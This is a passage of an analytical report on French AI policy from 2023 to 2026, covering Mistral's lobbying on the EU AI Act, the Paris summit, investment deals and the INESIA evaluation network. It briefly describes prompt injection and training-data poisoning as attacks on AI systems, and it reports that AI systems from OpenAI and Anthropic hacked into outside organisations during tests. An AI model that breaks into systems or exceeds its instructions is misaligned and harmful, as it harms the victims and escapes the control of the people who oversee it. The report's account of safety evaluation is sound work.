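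The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), issued less than two weeks before the joint paper leaked, allowed Cédric O to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, under binding conditions. In that job he could not approach his former departments until 20 May 2025. He also could not approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former members of his staff who still held public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.

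The opinion covered only the Artefact post and did not mention Mistral. Similar conditions on Cédric O's work for Mistral would have barred him from lobbying Bruno Le Maire, who was economy minister throughout this period, but not from talking to the President, who is not a member of the government, or to the EU institutions. The criminal offence would also have been hard to apply. The HATVP reasoned in its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) that he could not have supervised an education company he planned to create, because it did not yet exist. Mistral did not exist either while he was a minister.

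In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file does not establish that he broke the rules. Three months later, the authority approved his education company, again with conditions.

The matter came up again in February 2026, when deputies questioned Jean Maïa before his reappointment as the HATVP's president. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), the deputy Philippe Latombe described an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions on its behalf. He said press reports had made some of the authority's decisions look too permissive. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions, and that a new inspection plan was meant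 to help.

The documents establish Cédric O's jobs, shareholding and lobbying role, and the limits the HATVP placed on some of his other work. The claim that he or Mistral changed the French position is an inference from timing, from the similarity between the company's arguments and the government's, and from reports about his connections. Taylor Wessing wrote that the three governments had made a U-turn under pressure from their domestic AI companies, and Social Europe wrote that Cédric O was known to have the President's ear. Neither cited a meeting or message in which he persuaded anyone in government.

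The absence of such a record proves little, because the French lobbying register does not cover European decisions, according to slides by the HATVP (2022). But the French position has other plausible explanations. The President had made catching up in AI a national aim in 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and might have resisted the rules without any lobbying. Italy, which had no company of comparable standing, took the same position. Mistral probably strengthened an existing preference and gave ministers a French company to cite as an example, but the evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion.

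Cédric O told the committee of inquiry that his positions had not changed at all when he moved from government to Mistral, and that the provisions he objected to entered the negotiations only in September 2023. He is roughly right about the stricter tier for powerful models, which took shape that autumn. But duties on general-purpose AI were already under discussion in May 2022, when he was still minister and France, which held the Council presidency, circulated a text that included them. This does not prove that Paris wanted those duties, because a presidency drafts compromises for all the member states.

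### The compromise and France's vote

The negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The table compares the joint paper with the Act as adopted.

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that sign a code of conduct | Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with lighter duties for many open-source models |
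| Basic duties | A model card on capabilities and limits | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | Safety testing, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines from the Commission of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

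The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Cédric O told the committee of inquiry that developers above the threshold have to ask for authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

France failed to keep binding rules out of the Act, but the compromise moved some way towards its position. Most models have only the basic duties, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other lobby watchdogs, one French and one German, complained that the Act had largely exempted general-purpose AI. That overstates the case, given the fines and compulsory testing, but it is closer to the truth for less powerful models.

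France kept its objections open into January 2024 while it looked for allies. France, Germany and Italy together represented about 47 per cent of the EU's population, well over the share needed for a blocking minority, but they also needed a fourth country. Then Germany announced that it would support the text, and France had no realistic way to block it. On 2 February 2024 all 27 ambassadors approved the Act in Coreper. France asked that the EU protect trade secrets when applying the transparency rules and avoid overburdening companies that have high-risk systems. Ministers formally adopted the Act on 21 May.

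Later that February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Jacobin wrote that the deal undercut the story of a small European company taking on the American giants, which had helped the French government's case. But the announcement came after the vote and does not show what ministers knew when they wrote the joint paper.

### The code of practice and the Omnibus

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to the code of practice, which independent experts drafted under the Commission's AI Office. The Council did not vote on the code, so there is no French vote to examine. France had a say mainly through the AI Board, on which each member state has a seat, and this left little public record of what the French government wanted.

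Two campaign groups accused large technology companies, mainly American ones, of pressing the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. When the Commission presented the final draft in July 2025, Mistral's founders were among the European business leaders who signed a letter asking for a delay to the Act. Dozens of start-ups had asked for a pause in its enforcement a few days earlier, according to BeBeez. Mistral nevertheless signed the code that month. The letter its founders signed is not evidence of the French government's position, even though Mistral and the government had agreed in 2023.

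The government was more open about the high-risk rules. On 18 November 2025 France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, where they reportedly supported postponing those rules by a year. The next day the Commission proposed the "digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law that included such a delay.

Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, appeared before the Assembly's economic affairs committee on 13 January 2026. Chatelain asked for her position on the Omnibus, worried that the package might undo the EU's data protection rules. Le Hénanff replied in one sentence that it aimed to simplify the rules on AI and data protection so that European companies could compete better with the American giants (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 41*, 2026). She did not address Chatelain's concern. She also told the committee that the government was introducing Mistral's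 products across the ministries, which made the state a customer of a company with a strong interest in the rules the state was negotiating.

Before talks on the AI Act resumed in May 2026, Mistral and six other European companies, including Siemens and Nokia, asked the EU to "reduce and simplify" its digital rules, according to The Stack. By the end of May, the EU had decided to delay the high-risk duties on recruitment tools until December 2027, according to ActuIA's *Ethics, Trust & Regulation*.

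The AI part of the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. French regulators, who share enforcement of the Act with the Commission, must therefore wait longer to apply these rules.

Cédric O regretted the delay. He told the committee of inquiry that the high-risk rules were bad for his new business, which sells educational AI products to parents, but that they should apply to anyone who puts AI tools in children's hands. By then, his view was closer to France's 2023 position than the government's was. The joint paper had argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI instead of models, and the duties the Omnibus postponed apply to uses.

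## The expert commission, the Paris summit and the investment deals, 2023 to mid-2026

While French diplomats negotiated the AI Act in Brussels, the executive also set the direction of AI policy at home, mostly without new legislation. It asked experts for a plan, hosted an international summit and persuaded foreign investors to build data centres in France.

### The commission on generative AI

On 19 September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee of fifteen experts on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code). She had promised it three weeks earlier at a meeting of French business leaders. According to Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023), she wanted proposals within six months for adapting the national strategy. The committee later became known as the AI Commission.

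Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure and spent twenty years at the telecoms company Orange. Several members worked for companies that develop AI, including Joëlle Barral of Google, Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral. Matignon listed Cédric O as a consultant and former minister, without mentioning his work for Mistral. Other members included academic researchers, a law professor and an official of the CFDT trade union. No deputy or senator sat on the commission, and no member represented an organisation working mainly on catastrophic risks from AI.

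The commission described its work as independent of government and Parliament. It held 23 plenary sessions and 600 hearings, and nearly 7,000 people answered its online consultation. The final recommendations reflected a majority view, so no single company dictated them. But Cédric O and at least one other member had a commercial interest in the AI Act, which France was still negotiating. The commission's report approved of France's position in those talks, describing it as an attempt to reconcile protection with innovation.

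Borne had created the commission as Prime Minister, but its report went to the President on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. She had left office by then. Two weeks later, Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions to OPECST, Parliament's science and technology office, according to the Assemblée nationale.

### A plan costing 27 billion euros

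The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) made 25 recommendations, which would cost about 5 billion euros of public money a year for five years. The table lists the largest items and the two most directly related to AI safety.

| Recommendation | Cost over five years, in millions of euros |
|---|---|
| A European semiconductor industry suited to AI | 7,700 |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | 5,500 |
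| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 |
| Data and AI in healthcare | 3,000 |
| Wider use of AI tools across the economy | 2,600 |
| Global governance of AI | 300 |
| Evaluation of AI systems | 15 |
| All 25 recommendations | about 27,000 |

The commission justified the expense by estimating that AI could raise France's annual output by 250 to 420 billion euros by 2034. It assumed that AI would lift productivity growth as much as digital technology had in the United States around 2000 for the lower figure, and as much as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s for the higher one. The commission acknowledged that the size of the gains was uncertain.

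Some proposals, such as a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, needed a statute. The executive could carry out others on its own. For example, the commission wanted "AI cafés" where the public could discuss the technology, and in May 2024 the President asked an advisory council, the Conseil national du numérique, to organise them. The government later set a target of reaching two million people by the end of 2027.

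The commission had asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024, but the government did not launch one until February 2025. A Sénat report later put the total cost of the national strategy's three phases at 2.4 billion euros, less than half of what the commission wanted the state to spend in a single year.

### How the report treated catastrophic risk

The commission divided the risks of generative AI into imperfections (such as bias and invented facts), malicious uses (such as cyberattacks) and systemic risks to society or humanity as a whole. It wrote that existing systems would not end humanity, and that an existential threat was hypothetical and might never materialise. It thought this possibility should not dominate AI policy but did call for vigilance. It therefore considered it essential for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, although it allocated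 only about 0.06 per cent of its budget to evaluation.

The commission stated that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. This claim went further than the evidence the commission cited, a study by the American research organisation RAND that covered only the planning of large-scale biological attacks. The study dates from January 2024, so it also provides little evidence about later models.

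The commission expected machines to gradually overtake people in more and more fields, at an uncertain pace. The bad future it described included weakened democracy, displaced workers and a few companies controlling the technology, but not people losing control of AI systems.

It also opposed putting a single authority, such as a French "AI Safety Office", in charge of enforcing the AI Act, arguing that AI would spread everywhere, so every sector's regulator needed to learn about it. This makes sense for products like medical devices, which a health regulator already knows well, but is less convincing for frontier models, which do not belong to any one sector.

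### The President's special envoy

The commission wanted France to use an upcoming international summit to found a World AI Organization. States would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies and other groups would hold the rest. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

Bouverot was still co-chairing the commission when one of Macron's aides asked her to organise the summit. She became the President's special envoy. The Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot* places this post in the Office of the President. It is unpaid, and Parliament does not vote on the appointment. An envoy has no administration of her own and cannot sign decrees, so she relies on ministries to carry out the work. Her influence comes from speaking for the President, who can withdraw it at any time.

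This arrangement protected the summit from domestic politics. Three Prime Ministers held office between the commission's report and the summit, and Macron lost his remaining control of the Assembly in the 2024 election, but his envoy stayed in charge of the preparations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that France's "streamlined executive power" usually keeps internal politics from derailing its partnerships with other countries. France and China published a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024.

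The arrangement also weakens accountability. Deputies can bring down a government, but they cannot remove an envoy. The foreign affairs committee heard Bouverot shortly before the summit, at a round table with a Google France executive and a foreign ministry adviser, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*. But deputies could not change the summit's agenda.

Bouverot also advises technology companies, according to her Paris Peace Forum biography, and co-chairs the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), which advises the government. The Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* still listed her as the President's special envoy for AI in 2026, after the summit had ended.

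### From Bletchley to Paris

The United Kingdom held the first of these summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the French summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks. Seoul's organisers were already widening the agenda, having dropped "safety" from the summit's name and added innovation and inclusion to its aims.

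France went much further. The commission complained in its report that discussion of existential risk had dominated the British summit, and presented France's greater emphasis on benefits as a position other countries could agree on. It proposed four subjects for the Paris meeting: AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. By July 2024 Bouverot was calling for "concrete action", as Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) reported. France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

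About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final declaration, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired a later hearing of the foreign affairs committee, suggested instead that the British wanted to leave their own industry room to progress.

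The declaration was not binding, and the summit did not create a World AI Organization. The summit launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial 400 million euros from governments and companies to pay for open AI tools and other projects. The commission had proposed a similar fund, but with about 500 million euros every year.

Safety researchers objected that the summit had pushed the most serious risks aside just as models were improving quickly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety prepared for the summit, said that leaders had missed a chance to take those risks seriously. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. Another complaint was that the declaration set up no way to check whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul, which were due at the Paris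 summit.

The organisers replied that they had never meant to choose between safety and progress. Bouverot said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that they had to do everything both to mitigate the risks and to help AI towards positive outcomes. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, defended the summit as an immense success before the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025 (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She argued that AI should also benefit countries with no AI companies of their own. She said the British had been closely involved in the preparations and that France still hoped to win them over. The government could also point to INESIA, the evaluation institute it had launched in January 2025.

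Chappaz had a good case on participation, because most countries do not develop frontier models and had little reason to attend a meeting only about the dangers of other countries' models. But the organisers did not have to drop the follow-up to Seoul in order to have a broad guest list, and her defence did not explain why the summit produced no new commitments from the companies that build frontier models.

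### The interministerial committee of 6 February 2025

Four days before the summit, Prime Minister François Bayrou chaired an interministerial committee on AI. Such a committee settles the government's plans and divides up the work, but it cannot change the law.

The ministers launched the third phase of the national AI strategy. The Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle set four priorities for funding from France 2030: computing infrastructure, training and attracting specialists, wider use of AI, and trusted AI. It told every ministry to present an AI plan by June 2025 and aimed to give all ministries a generative AI tool within a year. The government also planned to use public purchasing to support French AI companies.

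The committee left the larger announcements to the President, who also presented the third phase at the summit. The Cour des comptes (2025) noted that the outline of this phase became clear only over the following months. So the President and the Prime Minister announced the strategy before the government had worked out its contents.

### Private pledges and public money

At the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France. Chappaz confirmed to deputies that this was private money, mainly for data centres and other infrastructure. Parliament had no vote on it because the state was not promising to spend it. At the same time, the President of the European Commission announced a separate EU plan for 200 billion euros, including 50 billion of public investment.

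The President had been seeking such deals for some time. At the May 2024 edition of Choose France, his annual event for foreign investors, companies announced 15 billion euros of investment, including 7 billion for AI. Microsoft alone promised 4 billion. The 2025 total included a pledge from MGX, an Emirati investment fund. Macron negotiated that agreement himself with the Emirati president, according to Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026).

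In 2026 Macron persuaded SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, to pledge up to 75 billion euros for projects in France. His advisers called the wider AI effort "Project Marengo", after a battle that Napoleon won in 1800 by acting quickly. The project is a presidential campaign for investment rather than a programme in the state budget. In June Macron invited the heads of leading AI companies to a lunch at the G7 summit in Évian.

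The table separates the sums that politicians often mention together. They cannot simply be added up, because some pledges may overlap.

| Amount in euros | Who provides it | Type of money | Status by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 billion | Companies and investment funds | Private | Pledged in February 2025 |
| Up to 75 billion | SoftBank | Private | Pledged, with financing uncertain |
| 10 billion | Fluidstack, a cloud-computing company | Private | Pledged in 2025, then abandoned |
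| 2.5 billion | The French state, since 2018 | Public | Invested, according to the government |

None of the private figures measures how much companies have spent. A pledge can cover many years and depend on loans, permits and customers that the investor does not yet have. Bloomberg questioned whether SoftBank could finance all its AI commitments, and Fluidstack's withdrawal shows that even a large pledge can be abandoned. A year after the summit, however, the planned capacity of MGX's project had doubled to 3 gigawatts.

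The public figure also calls for caution because it is the total budgeted for the strategy's first two phases, not the amount the state finally committed. Even so, the private pledges of 2025 were more than forty times the total public money the government claimed to have invested since 2018.

These deals suited a President without a majority, because he did not need the Assembly's agreement to court investors or to encourage large French companies to work with Mistral. Bloomberg noted that Macron's programme of tax cuts and labour reforms had stalled after the 2024 election, and that promoting France as an AI centre had become central to his economic message.

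### Sites, electricity and permits

Besides the President's attention, the state offered investors practical help. The interministerial committee published a list of 35 sites for data centres, covering 1,200 hectares in total. It said all of them could get high-capacity grid connections within a reasonable time, starting in 2027. The DGE, the economy ministry's department for industry, set up a team to help investors with any difficulties.

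Cheap, low-carbon electricity was the main attraction. EDF, the state-owned power company, offered eligible projects ten- to fifteen-year supply contracts. Large data centres could also get a tax reduction of 10.5 euros per megawatt-hour if they met certain conditions, including on environmental performance. Sites with heavy and predictable consumption could get a further 5.7 euros off the network charge.

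Permits depended more on Parliament. An earlier act on green industry had cut the target time for authorising industrial projects from nine months to six. It had also created a status for projects of major national interest, which speeds up changes to local planning rules and guarantees a quick grid connection. But data centres did not qualify for this status under the act, so in February 2025 the government needed a bill to extend it to them.

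The government also planned to exempt data centres from the national commission for public debate and to remove one level of appeal in court cases against them. It expected the change to appeals to save nine to eighteen months. The plans would give investors certainty but leave residents fewer chances to object. By June 2026, Bloomberg was reporting local resistance over water, electricity and housing.

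Electricity supply could also become a constraint. SoftBank's three planned sites in northern France would need roughly 3 gigawatts, nearly twice the output of the country's newest nuclear plant. Together with the MGX project, they would use about 53 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly at full power. France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, so it could supply both projects at present, but they would use more than half of its surplus.

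Control over sites and grid connections also gives the executive some bargaining power over AI companies. The measures announced in February 2025 used that power to attract investment, and they set no safety conditions for the models companies would train in the new data centres.

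## The security and evaluation bodies under the Prime Minister, 2025 to 2026

The government launched INESIA, the institute for evaluating AI and its security, on 31 January 2025, six days before the interministerial committee met. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, announced the launch, according to Indiplomacy. INESIA and the security services around it do much of the French state's technical work on AI safety. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the Prime Minister, is involved in most of that work.

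### A network called an institute

INESIA's mission is to bring together existing bodies, as Campus France explained in *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Only one of INESIA's four members reports to the Prime Minister.

| Member | Who oversees it | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | The Prime Minister, through the SGDSN | Testing the security of computer systems |
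| Inria, the computer science institute | The research and economy ministries | Research on evaluation methods |
| LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory | The economy ministry | More than 1,500 past evaluations of AI systems |
| PEReN, a unit of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms | The economy, culture and digital ministers | Tools for regulators |

LNE has the longest record in testing AI, having specialised in the field for more than fifteen years, working on robots and on systems that process language or images (LNE, 2025). Much of that experience predates today's general-purpose models, and measuring how accurately a system does a set task is different from finding out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

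INESIA appears to have no legal personality, so its members, rather than INESIA itself, employ people, sign contracts and own equipment. Bringing existing bodies together in this way did not require a statute.

The SGDSN and the economy ministry's DGE jointly steer INESIA. The SGDSN approaches AI as a security matter, while the DGE also has to help French AI companies grow. Neither can give the other orders, so a serious disagreement would go to Matignon for a decision, as other disputes between ministries do.

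The United Kingdom had set up its own institute in November 2023, so the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle was wrong to call INESIA a first in Europe, unless "Europe" means the European Union. INESIA has also struggled to become known. Eighteen months after its launch, Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) still called it the "future" institute.

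### The programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA's members worked together during 2025 without a published plan. The institute released its first roadmap about a year after its launch, and LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes the roadmap's eleven projects. The foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale later heard that the roadmap was among the strategies updated in 2025 at the request of the President and the Prime Minister, along with the national strategies for space and cybersecurity. The Élysée therefore had some say in INESIA's work, even though the institute formally answers to Matignon and the economy ministry.

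The first group of projects supports regulation. INESIA is to give evaluation tools to the French regulators that enforce the AI Act. The government named at least sixteen of these regulators in September 2025. The DGE also holds a quarterly meeting to update INESIA's members on changes in how the Act is applied. These projects follow from the decision to spread enforcement across many regulators, few of which could build their own testing teams.

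In another project in this group, ANSSI and PEReN are building an open-source reference library for testing software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, is helping them. They plan to run the tests on public content, which LeMagIT expects them to take from social networks. The choice of material matters because a detector that works on clean laboratory samples may fail on a video that users have compressed, cropped and reposted many times.

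The fourth regulatory project, SEPIA, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems and of security products that use AI. ANSSI has led it since 2025, working with Inria, LNE, the armed forces' AI agency and accredited security laboratories. The partners first list the known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and they had begun listing the attacks by early 2026. They then develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. Outside auditors will carry out these tests, and ANSSI will probably certify the auditors.

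The second group deals with systemic risks and comes closest to what AI safety researchers mean by evaluation. INESIA's members want to identify the most relevant research, list and assess the ways of reducing each risk, and build test datasets. They plan to do the same for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The group also includes a project to secure France's place among the world's AI safety institutes.

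LeMagIT presents the work on systemic risk as a counterweight to the developers' own analyses. It says that for the most serious risks, such as offensive hacking or biological weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what developers report about their own models. That was a fair description of France in early 2026, but not of the United States or Britain, where government institutes had already tested models for some of these risks.

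A third group will organise open competitions on specific evaluation tasks, but the details are still to come. The remaining projects serve the other three groups. INESIA's members will follow new research, hold annual scientific days and build shared software and hardware for testing. They also plan to maintain rankings of models and agents.

Those rankings could become INESIA's most visible product, but the roadmap, as LeMagIT reports it, does not specify which models INESIA will test, what access its testers will have or when the main deliverables are due. LeMagIT also reported no staff numbers, budget or test results from the institute's first year. INESIA's members have their own resources. Around the beginning of October 2026, for example, Inria launched a 13.5 million euro research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du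 programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is nearly the 15 million euros the AI Commission had wanted the state to spend on evaluation over five years.

### Access to models, and the British comparison

How much an evaluator can learn depends heavily on its access. Anyone can buy access to a released model and send it questions. A developer can give a testing institute more, such as a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, so the institute can see what the model could do if someone got around them. Testing before release is even more useful, because the developer can then fix a problem or delay the launch. Testers who have the model's weights, the numbers set in training, can also study how the model works inside and retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold.

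Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, told journalists in late 2026 that evaluating models would remain utopian if developers refused to share some information, such as the weights (Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse*). He wanted closer relations with developers, and thought Inria and its partners had to earn them through scientific credibility, by developing their own criteria and test benches. He seemed to assume that France could not demand access.

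The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot demand it either. It is part of a government department, no statute gives it power over developers, and it tests models by agreement with the companies. The main difference is that AISI has its own team and budget, whereas INESIA's members have other jobs to do. In 2025 AISI reported funding of 66 million pounds a year and more than 100 technical staff.

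| | INESIA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A network steered by two government departments | Part of one government department |
| Power to make a developer hand over a model | None | None |
| Staff and budget | LeMagIT reported no figures | More than 100 technical staff and 66 million pounds a year (2025) |
| Testing before release | None mentioned in LeMagIT's account | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |

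AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute's agreements gave it early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also reported that such access was fragile. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI for testing, though American bodies had access. De Zoete wrote that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro asked both companies to confirm this but had received no reply when it published.

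The European Union had a similar experience. In September 2026 Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 after months of negotiation over how much ENISA could see. American restrictions on foreign access had complicated the talks. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

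If the best-equipped institute in Europe can lose access at short notice, INESIA cannot rely on credibility alone to get it. One developer, Mistral, is easier for France to reach, and the government has some influence over it as a customer. But officials would learn little about the most capable American models from tests of Mistral's.

### The SGDSN

The SGDSN is one of the Prime Minister's services. Its head, Nicolas Roche, told the Assemblée nationale that its two missions are to coordinate ministries on defence and national security and to oversee several agencies that depend directly on it. He said it did this work for the Prime Minister, the whole government and the President.

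The President and the Prime Minister share responsibility for defence, and the SGDSN prepares the President's defence council meetings. When the two are on good terms, this gives the President a way to influence AI security without relying on the minister for AI. In a cohabitation, the SGDSN would have to work for opposing camps.

Roche first appeared before the Assembly's defence committee on 5 November 2025, to discuss the national strategic review (*Compte rendu n° 16*, 2025). He was still in post on 2 February 2026, when he spoke about the review at the Sorbonne (Chaire Grands enjeux stratégiques contemporains, *Revue nationale stratégique de 2025 et stratégie nationale de résilience*, 2026).

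ANSSI is the largest unit in the organisation chart in the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*, with 696 staff. A further 305 people run the state's classified information systems. VIGINUM has 56 staff, and the directorate for international, strategic and technological affairs, which covers arms exports and the spread of weapons, has 63. Agnès Romatet-Espagne was the directorate's head when she gave evidence to the defence committee in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026).

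The 2026 budget gave the SGDSN 318 million euros in payment credits, 23 million more than the year before, according to the Sénat. A separate Sénat report put the rise in money and staff for this part of the budget at 6 per cent. The extra money and staff went to cybersecurity, countering foreign digital interference and supporting the intelligence services. These figures cover far more than AI, so they don't show how many SGDSN staff work on it.

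The SGDSN steers INESIA and is also the parent body of ANSSI, one of the institute's members. ANSSI therefore has direct access to the people who set the institute's priorities, which Inria and LNE do not have. The SGDSN's position may also lead the institute to focus on security questions over harms that matter less to a defence secretariat, such as discrimination.

### ANSSI and VIGINUM

The government created ANSSI in 2009, and it is nicknamed the state's "cyber firefighter", according to the chair of an Assemblée nationale hearing with its director general, Vincent Strubel. The agency detects attacks, helps victims recover and secures activities essential to the country. Parliament was considering new powers for it in the cybersecurity bill.

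AI affects ANSSI's work in two ways. When companies and ministries install AI systems, attackers gain new targets. An attacker might tamper with the data used to train a model, or hide instructions in a document that a model will read. Attackers can also use AI to write malicious software or search for weaknesses faster than people can.

ANSSI addressed the first problem in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which it presented on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The document sets out the cyber risks to AI systems and recommends ways to deal with them. According to ANSSI, 19 foreign partners and five French institutions signed it, including Inria, LNE and PEReN. Those three and ANSSI are the four members of INESIA, which had launched only a week earlier. The document covers the security of AI systems in general, and the four members did not test any particular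 model for it.

ANSSI already uses outside laboratories to help test ordinary security products. A company pays an accredited laboratory to attack its product, the laboratory reports what it found, and ANSSI decides whether to issue a certificate. SEPIA would extend this approach to AI. It would be quick to set up because the laboratories already exist, and private money would pay for much of the testing.

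Certification suits some AI risks better than others. A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, but developers often update their models. More importantly, an AI system that is secure against intruders can still help its own user plan an attack. ANSSI's traditional methods are good at showing whether outsiders can take over a system, but they were not designed to find dangerous capabilities in a model or to show whether an agent will exceed its instructions.

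That gap became harder to ignore in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had hacked into outside organisations during tests. If an AI agent broke into a French ministry or hospital, ANSSI would handle it like any other cyberattack. INESIA's project on agents is where the government could study why a model would do this.

VIGINUM, created by decree in 2021, looks for foreign campaigns that manipulate public debate online. It searches public posts for signs of coordination, such as networks of fake accounts repeating the same story, and tries to trace them to a foreign state or its helpers. Generative AI makes these campaigns cheaper because one person can produce many different texts and images. VIGINUM's analysts look at who spreads a message and how, as well as the message itself. This is one reason their knowledge is useful to engineers building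 detectors, who otherwise tend to study each image or text by itself.

### AMIAD, outside the Prime Minister's services

The armed forces have their own AI agency, AMIAD, which the government created in 2024 under the Ministry of the Armed Forces. It develops AI for military use and belongs to neither the SGDSN nor INESIA. The armed forces' share of the national strategy was also separate.

The separation is also legal. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the regulators that INESIA supports have no authority over AMIAD's work. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, announced that defence AI was now an "essential security interest" of the nation, according to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). EU treaty law uses the same phrase for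 matters on which a state may depart from the common rules, such as buying weapons. The announcement made military AI more clearly a national matter.

AMIAD has ties to the civilian bodies. It takes part in SEPIA and signed ANSSI's document on cyber risk. Military and civilian systems often use the same models and share the same weaknesses, so both sides benefit from comparing attacks. But the armed forces have good reason to keep the results of tests on their own systems secret, and INESIA's plan to publish its tools and rankings will hardly apply to those results.

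### France in the international network

Several governments set up a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and France joined before it had an institute of its own. INESIA now represents France in the network. The members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and agreed to concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported.

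The narrower subject helped keep the American government involved, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test properly. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of these institutes, hosted the San Diego meeting and said it would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. But the narrower subject also means the network offers less guidance on what a government should do when a model fails a test.

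In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. The text covers method and does not report joint tests of particular models. According to UK AISI, whose government coordinates the network in 2026, members increasingly agreed on the core principles but left several questions open, including how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them. The same model can behave differently once a company has connected it to email accounts, databases or payment tools, so results for the model alone may mislead.

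The network, known as NAAIMES, followed this in July with a guide for organisations new to testing. The guide covers only existing automated evaluations, most of which measure capabilities (NAAIMES, 2026). Testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, and software scores the answers. Some tasks are multiple choice, while others let the model write its own answers, which are harder to score.

UK AISI lists three subjects in this follow-up work. The first is comparability, because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one lets it work longer or marks its answers more generously. The second is elicitation, or getting the model to show its real ability. A model that fails with a poor prompt may succeed with a better one, so a tester who stops too early will overstate the model's safety. The third is record-keeping, because a crash in the test software can look like the model's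 failure unless someone reads the logs.

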